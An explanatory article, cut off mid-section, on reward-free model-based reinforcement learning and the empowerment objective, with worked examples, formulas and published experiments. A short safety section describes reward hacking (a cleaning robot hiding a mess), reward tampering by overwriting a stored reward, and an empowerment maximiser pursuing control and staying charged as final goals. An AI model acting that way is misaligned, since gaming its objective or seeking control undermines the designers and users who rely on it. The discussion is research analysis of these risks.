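# Reward-free model-based agents and empowerment as their objective

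## What does it mean to build an agent without a reward signal?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, programs or robots called agents act on their surroundings, observe the results and adjust their behaviour by trial and error. Usually, a designer supplies a reward signal, a number the agent receives at each step, and the learning algorithm searches for the behaviour that produces the largest total. Reward-free model-based agents receive no reward signal. They have a model of how the world responds to their actions, usually a learned one, and choose what to do according to some other objective. A prominent candidate is empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much control an agent has over its own future.

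### The standard picture

A robot vacuum can serve as an example. It cleans a home that has only a kitchen and a hall, with a charging dock in the hall. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here, the state consists of which room the robot is in, whether the kitchen floor is dirty, and whether the battery is charged or empty, which makes eight possible states. The actions are what the robot can attempt: drive to the other room, run the brush, charge, or wait. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, for instance "if the kitchen is dirty, drive there and brush; otherwise go to the hall and charge".

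The transition kernel, written $P(s'|s,a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ given the present state $s$ and the action $a$. Suppose a raised threshold separates the two rooms and the robot clears it nine times in ten. From the hall, the action "drive" then leads to the kitchen with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in the hall with probability 0.1. If the battery goes flat in the kitchen, every action leads back to the same state with probability 1, so that state is called absorbing.

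The kernel depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. This is the Markov property, and it is less restrictive than it seems, because one can always enlarge the state until it contains the relevant history, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*. A real robot also rarely observes the whole state. The vacuum cannot see the kitchen floor from the hall, so it has to keep a belief about the floor's state.

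Now add the reward. The engineer decides that the robot receives 1 on the step in which it cleans a dirty kitchen and 0 on every other step. The return is the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the robot starts in the hall with a charged battery, and the kitchen stays clean once cleaned. If the robot clears the threshold on the first attempt and then brushes, the return is 0.9. If it fails once before succeeding, the return is 0.81. The expected return $V$ of the policy "drive until you are in the kitchen, then brush" satisfies $V = 0.9\,(0.9 \times 1 + 0.1\,V)$, which gives about 0.89. A policy that waits one step before setting off gets about 0.80. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected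 return.

The discount factor makes the robot prompt and also keeps the return finite when the interaction has no end. Murphy notes that one can read it as an assumption that the interaction stops at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, so the robot in the hall has no reason to cross to the kitchen, since the crossing itself earns no reward. The states, actions, kernel, reward function and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP.

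### What remains when the reward goes

A Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward function is a controlled Markov process. Park and Levine (2023), in *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL*, define it as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states and a transition kernel. The robot can still cross the threshold, clean the floor or strand itself in the kitchen, with the same probabilities as before, but no policy is better than any other. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that adding a reward function to a controlled Markov process produces an MDP. Each reward function someone might write for the same flat therefore gives a different decision problem.

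A reward is external if a designer fixed the rule for it in advance with a task in mind, even if the agent computes the reward itself. In the formal definition of an MDP, the environment sends the reward, but Murphy also draws an agent that computes its reward internally by comparing its state with its goal. Similarly, software on a real robot vacuum has to calculate the reward from a dirt sensor.

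### What a world model is for

A model-free agent never represents the transition kernel. Q-learning, a standard example, estimates the return that will follow each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. If every reward is zero, the estimates settle at zero and the agent has no basis for choosing between actions.

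A model-based agent has a world model, an estimate of $P(s'|s,a)$, which it can use to predict where an action would lead before trying it. By chaining predictions, it can compare whole plans and work out that a flat battery in the kitchen would leave it stuck. If the owner stops caring about the kitchen and wants the hall patrolled, the Q-learner's estimates become obsolete, but the world model still holds because the threshold and the battery have not changed. Another motive for using a model is that model-free methods may need a great many interactions with the environment to find a good policy, and for a physical robot each interaction takes time and causes wear.

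A world model does not produce behaviour by itself, though, because something must also rank the futures it predicts. Standard model-based methods learn the reward function along with the kernel, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that an agent with a model still needs a task-specific reward to learn a policy.

An agent that plans with a learned model can be misled by the model's errors, whether or not it plans for reward. Park and Levine call this problem model exploitation: the planner picks actions that the model wrongly predicts will turn out well. Long chains of predictions make it worse because the errors accumulate. Their example is Ant, a simulated walking robot whose physics is deterministic but whose contacts with the ground are too intricate for a learned model to capture fully.

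### Three meanings of "reward-free"

Researchers apply the word "reward-free" to three rather different arrangements, and a claim that holds for one of them may well fail for another.

The mildest approach only postpones the reward, so the agent still ends up as an ordinary reward maximiser. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the agent's work into two phases. During exploration, the agent moves through the environment for a number of episodes and records the states it visits and the actions it takes, without receiving any reward. During planning, it is given a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from the recorded data alone. The vacuum, for example, could explore the flat overnight and be given its task in the morning. This is demanding because the same data must work for any number of reward functions, including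 ones an adversary chose to expose gaps in the data. The paper proves that an efficient algorithm can meet this standard in environments with finitely many states.

Intrinsic motivation goes further by replacing the designer's reward with a quantity that the agent computes for itself from "the agent-environment history" and its current model (*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, 2017). Curiosity is the familiar example, and empowerment is another. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, treat empowerment as a kind of utility attached to each state. It measures the extent to which the agent's possible actions could make a difference that its own sensors would register. A charged robot in the hall can bring about several distinguishable futures, but a robot stranded in the kitchen with a flat battery can bring about only one. Its empowerment is therefore zero,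 which Salge and colleagues equate with the agent's death.

Salge and colleagues also distinguish empowerment from curiosity, which newcomers easily confuse with it. A curious agent leaves a familiar place to find something to learn, but an empowerment maximiser in a highly empowered state has no such reason to leave, even if it knows little about the rest of its environment. They therefore describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity-based methods, useful for identifying preferred states once the agent knows the local dynamics.

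An agent with intrinsic motivation still optimises a number, though the label "reward-free" can hide this. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) built a model-based agent around a mechanism called Pepper, which they describe as reward-free in both training and testing. The agent treats any reward as one more observation and learns its preferences from its own experience. They tested it on FrozenLake, a grid of frozen tiles and holes, after removing the usual reward of 10 for reaching the goal and penalty of 0.25 for moving into a hole. In an unchanging grid, the agent that learned preferences over states came to restrict itself to a small section. When they kept rearranging the tiles, its preferences stayed uncertain and it went on exploring. The designers prescribed neither behaviour, but the agent's planner still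 scores every plan by its expected free energy and picks the one with the lowest score. Expected free energy is a sum over future steps that combines what the agent expects to learn with how well the outcomes fit its preferences.

The most radical design plans without accumulating any total. The planner works out which states each course of action would reach and when, and it represents things like battery charge as additional states with their own limits. Thomas Ringstrom's proposed Self-Preserving Agent plans this way and chooses among its plans by how much each would change its empowerment.

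### Why anyone wants such an agent

One reason to build agents without a reward signal is that reward functions are hard to write. Jin and colleagues note that engineers often arrive at them by trial and error, revising the reward until the behaviour looks right. A sensible-looking revision can backfire. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. An engineer can avoid this by rewarding only the final result, but then the agent receives no feedback for nearly all of its experience and may never discover the behaviour that earns the reward. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, add that a reward function cannot express every ranking of policies that a designer might want.

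Another problem with rewards is that an agent that has optimised one reward in one well-defined environment often struggles when the task changes, and no designer can simulate in advance every world the agent will meet. Zhou and colleagues make this complaint about task rewards and extend a version of it to intrinsic motivation. In their Minecraft example, an agent that seeks empowerment in a forest builds a wooden fortress suited to the local terrain, but the fortress is useless once the agent is in a desert. They conclude that an agent should instead maximise control over its own store of knowledge. The forest agent is a thought experiment and not a test result, but it illustrates a fair point, that removing the designer's reward does not by itself make what the agent acquires useful in other environments.

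Animals are another example, since nobody supplies them with a score. Salge and colleagues observe that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and that they don't decide this by working out how it affects their chances of survival. An animal that touches fire pulls back because it hurts, and pain here is a proxy for a danger the animal cannot calculate. A well-fed animal in no pain may still explore. Salge and colleagues argue that natural selection gives too little direct feedback to shape a separate response to every situation, so a general drive to keep options open would have been useful to evolve. They offer this as a hypothesis and say that the work on empowerment is not yet a conclusive argument for it. Sajid and colleagues, who start from the same observation about living things, mention kleptomania as a case of preferences that can develop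 in this way and conflict with a person's objective goals. The analogy supports the idea that an agent can behave coherently without a task reward, but it doesn't show that the agent would behave well.

These motives favour some arrangements more than others. Postponing the reward helps when tasks change, because one body of experience serves many of them, but somebody still has to write the reward function eventually, and the delay doesn't make it easier to write. Designers avoid that work only if the agent never receives a reward function. However, as Salge and colleagues acknowledge, an empowerment maximiser will not seek out the state its users want unless that state happens to be a highly empowered one. For example, a robot vacuum that maximises its own options has no particular reason to clean.

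### The question for safety

People who worry about the behaviour of very capable agents use the term "instrumental convergence" for the claim that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. On this view, a machine that makes paperclips and a machine that explores galaxies would both have reason to secure energy and stay in operation.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what the designers intended. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of collecting it.

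Reward tampering, also known as wireheading, means taking control of the process that produces the reward. The vacuum would be tampering if it overwrote the reward stored in its memory without cleaning the kitchen.

The simplest reason to think an agent without a reward signal might be safer is that it has no reward process to seize and no designer's score to game. Instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt this. A reward maximiser values control over its surroundings only as far as that control raises the return. The vacuum in the example charges its battery because a flat one would stop it from cleaning the kitchen, and once the kitchen is clean for good, its reward function gives it no reason to keep the battery charged. An empowerment maximiser always has a reason to. Zhou and colleagues recommend empowerment as a general-purpose objective precisely because it measures something useful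 for almost any final goal. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore pursues control as its final goal, so it is unclear whether removing the reward makes an agent safer.

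## What is empowerment and how is it calculated?

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed a way to measure how much control an agent has. It treats the agent's actions as messages sent through the world to the agent's own sensors. An agent with a hundred possible actions controls nothing if its sensors would register the same result after every one. If it can reliably bring about either of two results that it can tell apart, it has two futures to choose from. The measure uses three quantities from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication lines.

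### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. If a random quantity $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. When there are $N$ equally likely outcomes the formula reduces to $\log_2 N$, so eight of them give 3 bits.

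Mutual information measures how far one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. If $Y$ is an exact copy of a fair coin toss $X$, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated, the mutual information is 0.

A channel turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities $p(y|x)$, as a crackling telephone line does. The information that gets through depends on the line but also on the sender, since someone who repeats the same symbol for ever conveys nothing even over a perfect line. Channel capacity is the mutual information for the best possible mix of inputs:

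$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

Channel capacity is therefore a property of the channel alone. Klyubin and colleagues also point out that mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot separate cause from effect, which matters for a measure of control. Capacity, by contrast, assumes that the sender is free to set $X$ and measures the effect on $Y$.

### The definition

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

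$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_n \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent starts from and $n$ is the horizon. $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $p(a^n)$ is the probability of choosing each possible sequence, and $S_n$ is the sensor reading after the last action. Chaining the transition kernel $n$ times gives the channel, which is the probability of every final reading after every sequence. The 2005 formula does not condition on $s$. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* explains that an agent can use empowerment to choose actions only if it calculates a separate value for each situation.

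Empowerment uses the maximum mutual information over all action probabilities because it measures what the agent could do. Otherwise, an agent that habitually stands still would score zero everywhere. The simpler method of giving every action equal probability can understate how much choice the agent has. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) gives an example in which an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is less than 0.1 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, the right answer for two distinct options, and is reached when the last action has half the probability and the other 99 share the rest.

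Long horizons make the problem worse. In a three-state example by Jung and colleagues, one state is a dead end, and another has two actions that lead to different states. If all action sequences are equally likely, the effective number of futures from the state with two actions falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, because so many of the longer sequences finish in the dead end. Choosing the probabilities that maximize this number keeps it at 2.

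The distribution that achieves the maximum scores a state and does not predict what the agent will do there. An empowerment-driven agent calculates how it could affect the world and then moves towards states where it could affect the world more, which Salge and colleagues distinguish from actually using the actions in the proportions given by that distribution. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same distinction when the agent is a person.

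### Counting cells on a grid

Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and its sensor gives its position. If moves never fail, the action sequence determines the final cell, so $H(S_n|A^n)$ is zero and empowerment is the maximum of $H(S_n)$. Entropy is highest when every reachable cell is equally likely, so empowerment equals $\log_2$ of the number of reachable cells.

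| Starting point | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| Dead state | 1 state, 0 bits | 1 state, 0 bits |

Klyubin and colleagues give the number of cells an agent can reach within $n$ steps on open floor as $2n^2+2n+1$. Two steps allow 25 action sequences but only 13 destinations, because "north, east" and "east, north" end in the same cell, and five sequences return the agent to its starting cell. An agent that picked among the 25 sequences at random would end on its starting cell more often than on any other cell, and would transmit about 3.54 bits. It reaches the maximum of 3.70 bits only by choosing sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely.

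In the corner, walking into a wall has the same result as staying put, so it adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. A dead state is the extreme case, in which every sequence of actions has the same result. Klyubin and colleagues suggest adding a predator to such a world by assuming that once the agent is eaten, all its actions have the same effect.

### What noise does to the count

Now put the agent in a corridor with two actions, left and right. Each works nine times in ten and sends the agent the opposite way once in ten. If the agent uses both actions equally often, the two outcomes are equally likely and $H(S)$ is 1 bit. Someone who knows which action the agent chose is still unsure of the outcome by 0.47 bits, the entropy of the nine-in-ten coin. Empowerment is the difference:

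$$\mathcal{E}_1 = 1 - H(0.1) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states the agent can bring about. In the corridor, that number is $2^{0.53}$, or about 1.4. If each action worked only half the time, the agent would still end up left or right, and its position would be as hard for an observer to predict as before, but its empowerment would be 0.

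Empowerment grows with the variety of outcomes an agent can select, so randomness it can't control adds nothing, however much there is. Suppose the agent stands on a trapdoor that drops it into one of 13 cells at random, whatever it does. It could land in as many cells as it could reach in two steps on open floor, where its empowerment was 3.70 bits. On the trapdoor its empowerment is zero, because its actions don't affect where it lands.

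### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

The corridor's symmetry makes the best mix of actions obvious, but in general, finding the best mix requires a search. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972 for communication channels.

The robot vacuum from the previous section can illustrate the calculation. The robot is in the hall, and its sensor reports only which room it is in. Waiting always keeps it there, and driving gets it to the kitchen with probability 0.9, as before. With a horizon of one step, the calculation goes as follows.

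1. Start with equal probabilities, 0.5 for waiting and 0.5 for driving. Every action needs a probability above zero at this point, because the algorithm can never revive one that starts at zero.

2. Work out how likely each outcome is under this mix. The robot ends in the hall with probability 0.55 and in the kitchen with probability 0.45.

3. Give each action a score for how distinctive its outcomes are compared with the mix:

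$$d_a = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\log_2 \frac{P(s'|s,a)}{p(s')}$$

Waiting scores 0.86 bits, and driving scores 0.65 because a failed drive looks the same as waiting. The average of these scores, weighted by each action's probability, is the current estimate of empowerment, 0.758 bits.

4. Multiply the probability of each action by $2^{d_a}$ and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one. Waiting rises to 0.536 and driving falls to 0.464.

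5. Return to the second step with the new mix, and stop when the estimate barely changes.

After one update the scores are close, at 0.78 and 0.74. With more updates, they converge to 0.763 bits, with the robot waiting about 54% of the time. The gain over equal probabilities is tiny here, but in the example with 100 actions it was almost one bit.

Calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. To measure empowerment over $n$ steps, the algorithm treats each sequence as a single action and keeps a probability for each. The grid agent has 25 sequences at two steps, 3,125 at five and nearly 9.8 million at ten, even though it can reach only 221 different cells in ten steps. Jung and colleagues' version for continuous states compares every sequence with every other, so the work grows with the square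 of the number of sequences. With five actions, each extra step multiplies the work by 25. This calculation gives the empowerment of only one state, so an agent choosing where to move must repeat it for each state it is considering.

Salge and colleagues describe impoverished empowerment, a shortcut for approximating empowerment at longer horizons. It keeps only the few short action sequences that contribute most to empowerment and extends them from their endpoints. Larger environments need learned estimators instead of enumeration.

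### Horizon and sensors

The formula looks free of arbitrary choices, but it returns a number only after somebody has fixed a horizon and a sensor.

With a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny room can have the same empowerment as an agent in an open field, as long as it can't reach the walls in that step. In a 10 × 10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found values from 1 to 2.32 bits at one step and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits at ten. At ten steps, empowerment begins to distinguish well-connected junctions from remote corners. With a long enough horizon, the agent could reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every cell would score $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one cell to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful and knowledgeable that they could engage with the world only through limited beings.

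The horizon also changes which behaviour empowerment favours. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) consider a predator chasing its prey. The chase uses energy and time, which lowers the predator's empowerment in the short term, but a meal lengthens its life and so raises its empowerment over a longer period. They call the horizon the main free variable of the model.

A box experiment in the 2005 paper shows most clearly how the sensor affects empowerment. The agent walks on an open grid with a box in one cell, and its horizon is five steps. Without the box, it could reach 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits.

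If the agent can push the box and sense its position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but cannot sense it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box. A box that cannot move blocks the agent's way, which lowers empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits whether or not the agent senses it. The pushable box follows the same physics in both versions, so whether an empowerment maximiser approaches it or ignores it depends only on whether the agent can sense it.

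Klyubin and colleagues meant empowerment to include only control whose effects the agent can perceive. In a companion paper from the same year, they give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, your control over that neuron does not add to your empowerment.

Later researchers explicitly treat the sensor as a design decision. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents it as a matrix that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured empowerment in a survival game over the agent's inventory alone. They left out health and hunger because control over them would include the ability to make them worse.

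### Fixed sequences and policies that react

In the original definition, the agent commits to all $n$ actions in advance and looks at its sensor only at the end. Engineers call this open-loop control. A closed-loop agent can change its later actions based on what it observes along the way.

Over two steps, the vacuum's most reliable fixed sequence for reaching the kitchen is "drive, wait", which works with probability 0.9. "Drive, drive" is a poor choice because if the first drive succeeds, the second would take the vacuum back to the hall. Two-step open-loop empowerment is therefore still 0.76 bits. A vacuum that can react follows the rule "drive until you are in the kitchen, then wait" and gets there with probability 0.99, which raises its empowerment to 0.96 bits.

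Feedback complicates the mathematics, because the agent's actions now depend on its observations as well as the reverse. Ordinary mutual information between the two would mix influence in both directions. Philippe Capdepuy's solution was to use directed information, which Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define as

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

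At each step $i$, the formula adds the information that the actions so far give about the new observation $O_i$ beyond what earlier observations gave. Abel and colleagues start from a known result that the total mutual information splits exactly into this sum and a second quantity, the influence of observations on later actions. They generalise the second quantity into plasticity, a measure of how far experience can shape an agent.

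Capdepuy's version also counts everything the agent observes along the way, not just its last observation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives its upper bound as the number of steps times $\log_2$ of the number of actions. The grid agent on open floor reaches this bound. Over two steps, each of its 25 action sequences produces a different path, so it has 4.64 bits of empowerment, compared with 3.70 bits when only the endpoint counts.

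Feedback raises the vacuum's empowerment by a quarter because its actions sometimes fail and it can see when they have, as is true of most physical robots. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation. It may indeed make little difference in a grid where moves always succeed.

### Potential and effective empowerment

Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it measures what a state allows, which may be more than a particular agent knows how to do there. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call this maximum "potential empowerment". They use "effective empowerment" for the information that one given set of behaviours carries into the future, without maximisation. Capdepuy had already drawn the same distinction, using the term "actualized empowerment".

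Ji and colleagues work with skills, policies that the agent selects by a label $z$. For a given set of skills $\pi$, the two quantities are

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0) = I^{\pi}(Z; S_+ \mid s_0), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi} \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0)$$

where $S_+$ is the state at a randomly chosen future moment and the agent picks its skills with equal probability. On the open grid, an agent that has learned only "stay" and "go north" has an effective empowerment of 1 bit over one step. The potential empowerment of its cell is 2.32 bits. Any set of skills therefore gives a lower limit on the potential value, which is how learned estimators use them.

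Maximising potential empowerment leads to different behaviour from maximising effective empowerment. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak, from which many trails descend, and stays there. This hiker is in control, whereas a hiker with high effective empowerment exerts control by walking down a different trail each time. Claims about what "an empowerment maximiser" would do often depend on which hiker the writer has in mind. Most methods for learning skills produce agents that behave like the second.

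### The world and the agent's model of it

An agent's actual empowerment depends on its body and surroundings, but the agent must calculate it from its world model. Salge and colleagues note that the result is therefore an estimate, which errors in the model can distort. If the vacuum's model wrongly predicted that driving always succeeds, the robot would calculate its empowerment in the hall as 1 bit when it is really 0.76 bits.

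An agent with an accurate model may still have little empowerment if it cannot tell what situation it is in. Suppose a light switch is equally likely to be wired normally or upside down. Someone who knows the wiring can choose between light and dark, so their empowerment is 1 bit. Without that knowledge, their empowerment is 0, because either switch position is equally likely to produce light or darkness. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, empowerment without any knowledge of the situation is at most the average empowerment with partial knowledge, which is at most the average with full knowledge.

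In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to let a robot discover what matters in its surroundings. A Sony AIBO robot dog lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds while an infra-red sensor measured the distance to whatever lay ahead. For part of the time, a book stood in front of it. They then ran an evolutionary search, given no information about the book, for the two-state memory that most increased the robot's empowerment. When knowing about the book increased empowerment substantially, the search tended to find a memory that gave nearly the same increase, in effect by detecting the book. The experiment was deliberately simple, with one kind of action, one sensor and one thing that changed.

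### The original case for empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single utility function for every system and task. Their companion paper lists some measures of success that are specific to one kind of agent. More sugar around a bacterium gives it time to reach more places, higher status in its group gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more money in the bank lets a person do more things. Players of the board game Othello had already found a similar measure, called mobility, which is the number of moves available to a player. Empowerment extends mobility to worlds in which several moves can have the same result or the result of a move is uncertain.

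Advocates of empowerment claim three advantages for it. It is universal, because the same formula applies to a bacterium and a robot. It is task-independent, because nobody has to specify a goal. It is also local, because an agent needs to know only how its surroundings will respond over the next $n$ steps, so it gets feedback long before it could find out whether a decision helped it survive.

Empowerment is computed locally, which is an advantage, but the calculation leaves out anything beyond the agent's horizon. Salge and colleagues cite work in which the empowerment of a state, computed from its neighbourhood, matched how central that state was in the whole world. The two no longer matched when a pushable box was too far from the agent to fall within its horizon.

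Empowerment is less universal than claimed. The formula stays the same across systems, but the resulting behaviour depends on the horizon and the sensor. Salge and colleagues mention only "minor niche-dependent parameters" as exceptions. The box experiment suggests that these parameters are not so minor, since a designer can make the agent seek out or ignore an object without changing the formula.

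Researchers hope that a highly empowered state is a good starting point for whatever task comes later. Jung and colleagues compare it to a goalkeeper standing in the middle of the goal before a penalty. *The Geometry of Empowerment* contains the first formal results on whether this holds. In worlds with finitely many states, high potential empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to a later reward function, provided that function is drawn from a distribution with no preferred direction. When some kinds of reward are more likely than others, an empowered state may not help at all, and in continuous worlds a state can have unlimited empowerment and still offer almost no ability to adapt. Real tasks are rarely spread evenly over everything an agent could do, so the guarantee covers few practical cases.

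### Do animals behave as if they maximised it?

The biological claim behind this research is the behavioural empowerment hypothesis. As Salge and colleagues state it, evolution has produced organisms that, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. The weak form concerns only behaviour, while a stronger form holds that the agent computes its empowerment. A programmer can make a robot do this, but Salge and colleagues do not propose that animals do.

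The best-known evidence is a simulation from the 2008 paper. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and the agent can push the cart left or right. Klyubin and colleagues did not give the agent the goal of keeping the pole upright, as engineers normally would. At each moment it chose the push that led to the state with the higher ten-step empowerment, and this was enough to balance the pole. When the pole is near the vertical, the agent can still tip it in either direction, but beyond a critical angle the pole falls whatever the agent does, and empowerment drops to zero.

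Computing one empowerment value meant trying all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes from 625 slightly different starting points. A pole leaning while swinging back towards the vertical scored 0.07 bits more than an upright one, but the agent could not reach and hold that position.

Other simulations gave similar results. In the maze, cells with high empowerment tended to have short average distances to all other cells. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid. They found the expected high values in the centre, but also high values around a waiting passenger and, with the passenger aboard, around the destination. A taxi driver would need to visit these places, but the program had no information about fares. Klyubin and colleagues also used simulated evolution to design a sensor for an agent near a signal source. The sensors that gave the most empowerment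 measured position when the agent was close to the source and only direction when it was 12 or more cells away, which suggests how different senses might suit different niches.

These results show that empowerment often picks out states that people find sensible. They are much weaker evidence about animals, because no study compared the predictions with what an organism did. The researchers' choices also partly influenced the outcomes. The pole-balancing agent sensed only the pole's angle, so the set-up had already singled out the pole as the thing to control. Klyubin and colleagues also concede that counterexamples are easy to construct, such as a task of letting the pole fall to the right, which a controller that maximised empowerment would resist. They reply that an upright pole is still the better starting point, since an agent can drop it at any time but cannot raise it again. That is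 a fair defence of empowerment as preparation, but it leaves open what the agent should do once it has a goal.

Klyubin and colleagues also doubt that organisms measure or optimise empowerment directly. Calculating it requires a world model in which the agent can return to the same situation and try something else, which an animal cannot do in real life. They suggest that empowerment may have guided the discovery of useful behaviour, which evolution then turned into fixed drives such as hunger and avoidance of pain. If so, the weak hypothesis is hard to test, because an animal that eats out of hunger would usually behave like one that eats to keep its options open. A convincing test would need situations in which the known drives and empowerment favour different choices.

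## How can an agent learn a world model when no reward guides it?

The accuracy of a learned world model depends on the experience it was trained on. A robot vacuum that never leaves the hall can record ten thousand steps and still learn nothing about the kitchen. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward draws the agent towards the places that matter for the task, and mistakes about the rest of the world do little harm. An agent without a reward needs some other rule for choosing where to go and what to try, and that rule determines which parts of the world it models accurately.

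### Explore first, receive the task later

The two-phase protocol of Jin and colleagues, in which the agent explores first and receives a reward function afterwards, comes with a mathematical guarantee. During exploration, their algorithm sets a temporary reward for each state in turn, 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise. A standard learning algorithm then finds policies that reach the state about as often as the environment allows. The agent runs a random mixture of these policies and estimates the transition kernel from the recorded results. Once the agent receives the real reward function, it plans in the estimated model. The algorithm can ignore states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, since they contribute little to any return.

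The number of exploration episodes this takes is at most of the order

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{S^2 A\,\mathrm{poly}(H)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is how far the final policy may fall short of the best expected return, $\mathrm{poly}(H)$ is a polynomial in $H$, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the exploration, and so does halving the tolerance. The number of reward functions does not appear, because one set of records serves them all.

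The number of episodes grows with $S^2$ because the agent does not know its task while it explores. A transition kernel has an entry for every combination of state, action and next state, and any of them might matter for some reward. An agent that knows its reward from the start needs only a factor of $S$ instead of $S^2$. Jin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so a better algorithm could improve only the dependence on $H$ and the logarithms.

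The guarantee holds only when there are few enough states for the agent to work through them all. The vacuum in the two-room flat has eight, but a robot with a camera has more possible images than it could ever see. The robot therefore needs a way to judge in advance which unfamiliar places are worth visiting.

### Looking for what the model does not know

Curiosity-driven methods use the model's prediction errors to guide exploration. In the simplest version, the agent predicts the result of each action and scores the action by how wrong the prediction was. It then seeks out places where its predictions fail, and the new data improve them. A well-known failure of this approach is the "noisy TV" problem. Static on a screen stays unpredictable no matter how long the agent watches, so an agent that seeks prediction errors may watch it forever.

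Plan2Explore (Sekar and colleagues, 2020) guides exploration by disagreement between predictors rather than by prediction error. The agent trains several predictors on its experience and scores a possible future by how much their forecasts differ. The forecasts diverge where data are scarce. When the agent watches television static, the predictors all end up forecasting the same average picture, so their disagreement fades even though their errors do not. Plan2Explore trains its exploration policy on trajectories imagined by the world model, so the agent can head for places it expects to be informative instead of recognizing them only after a visit. Sekar and colleagues then used the finished model to learn tasks with little or no further practice in the real environment.

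*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes how later work mostly built on this recipe. LEXA (2021) paired the explorer with a second policy that practised reaching imagined goals. EUCLID (2023) gave the model several prediction heads, each for the dynamics under a different kind of behaviour. CIG (2026) scores each imagined step by the information it adds beyond earlier steps in the same trajectory.

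### Exploring by empowerment

Jung and colleagues asked whether empowerment could guide an agent in place of reward. They began with agents that knew the true transition probabilities. At each step, each agent took the action that led to the state with the highest empowerment.

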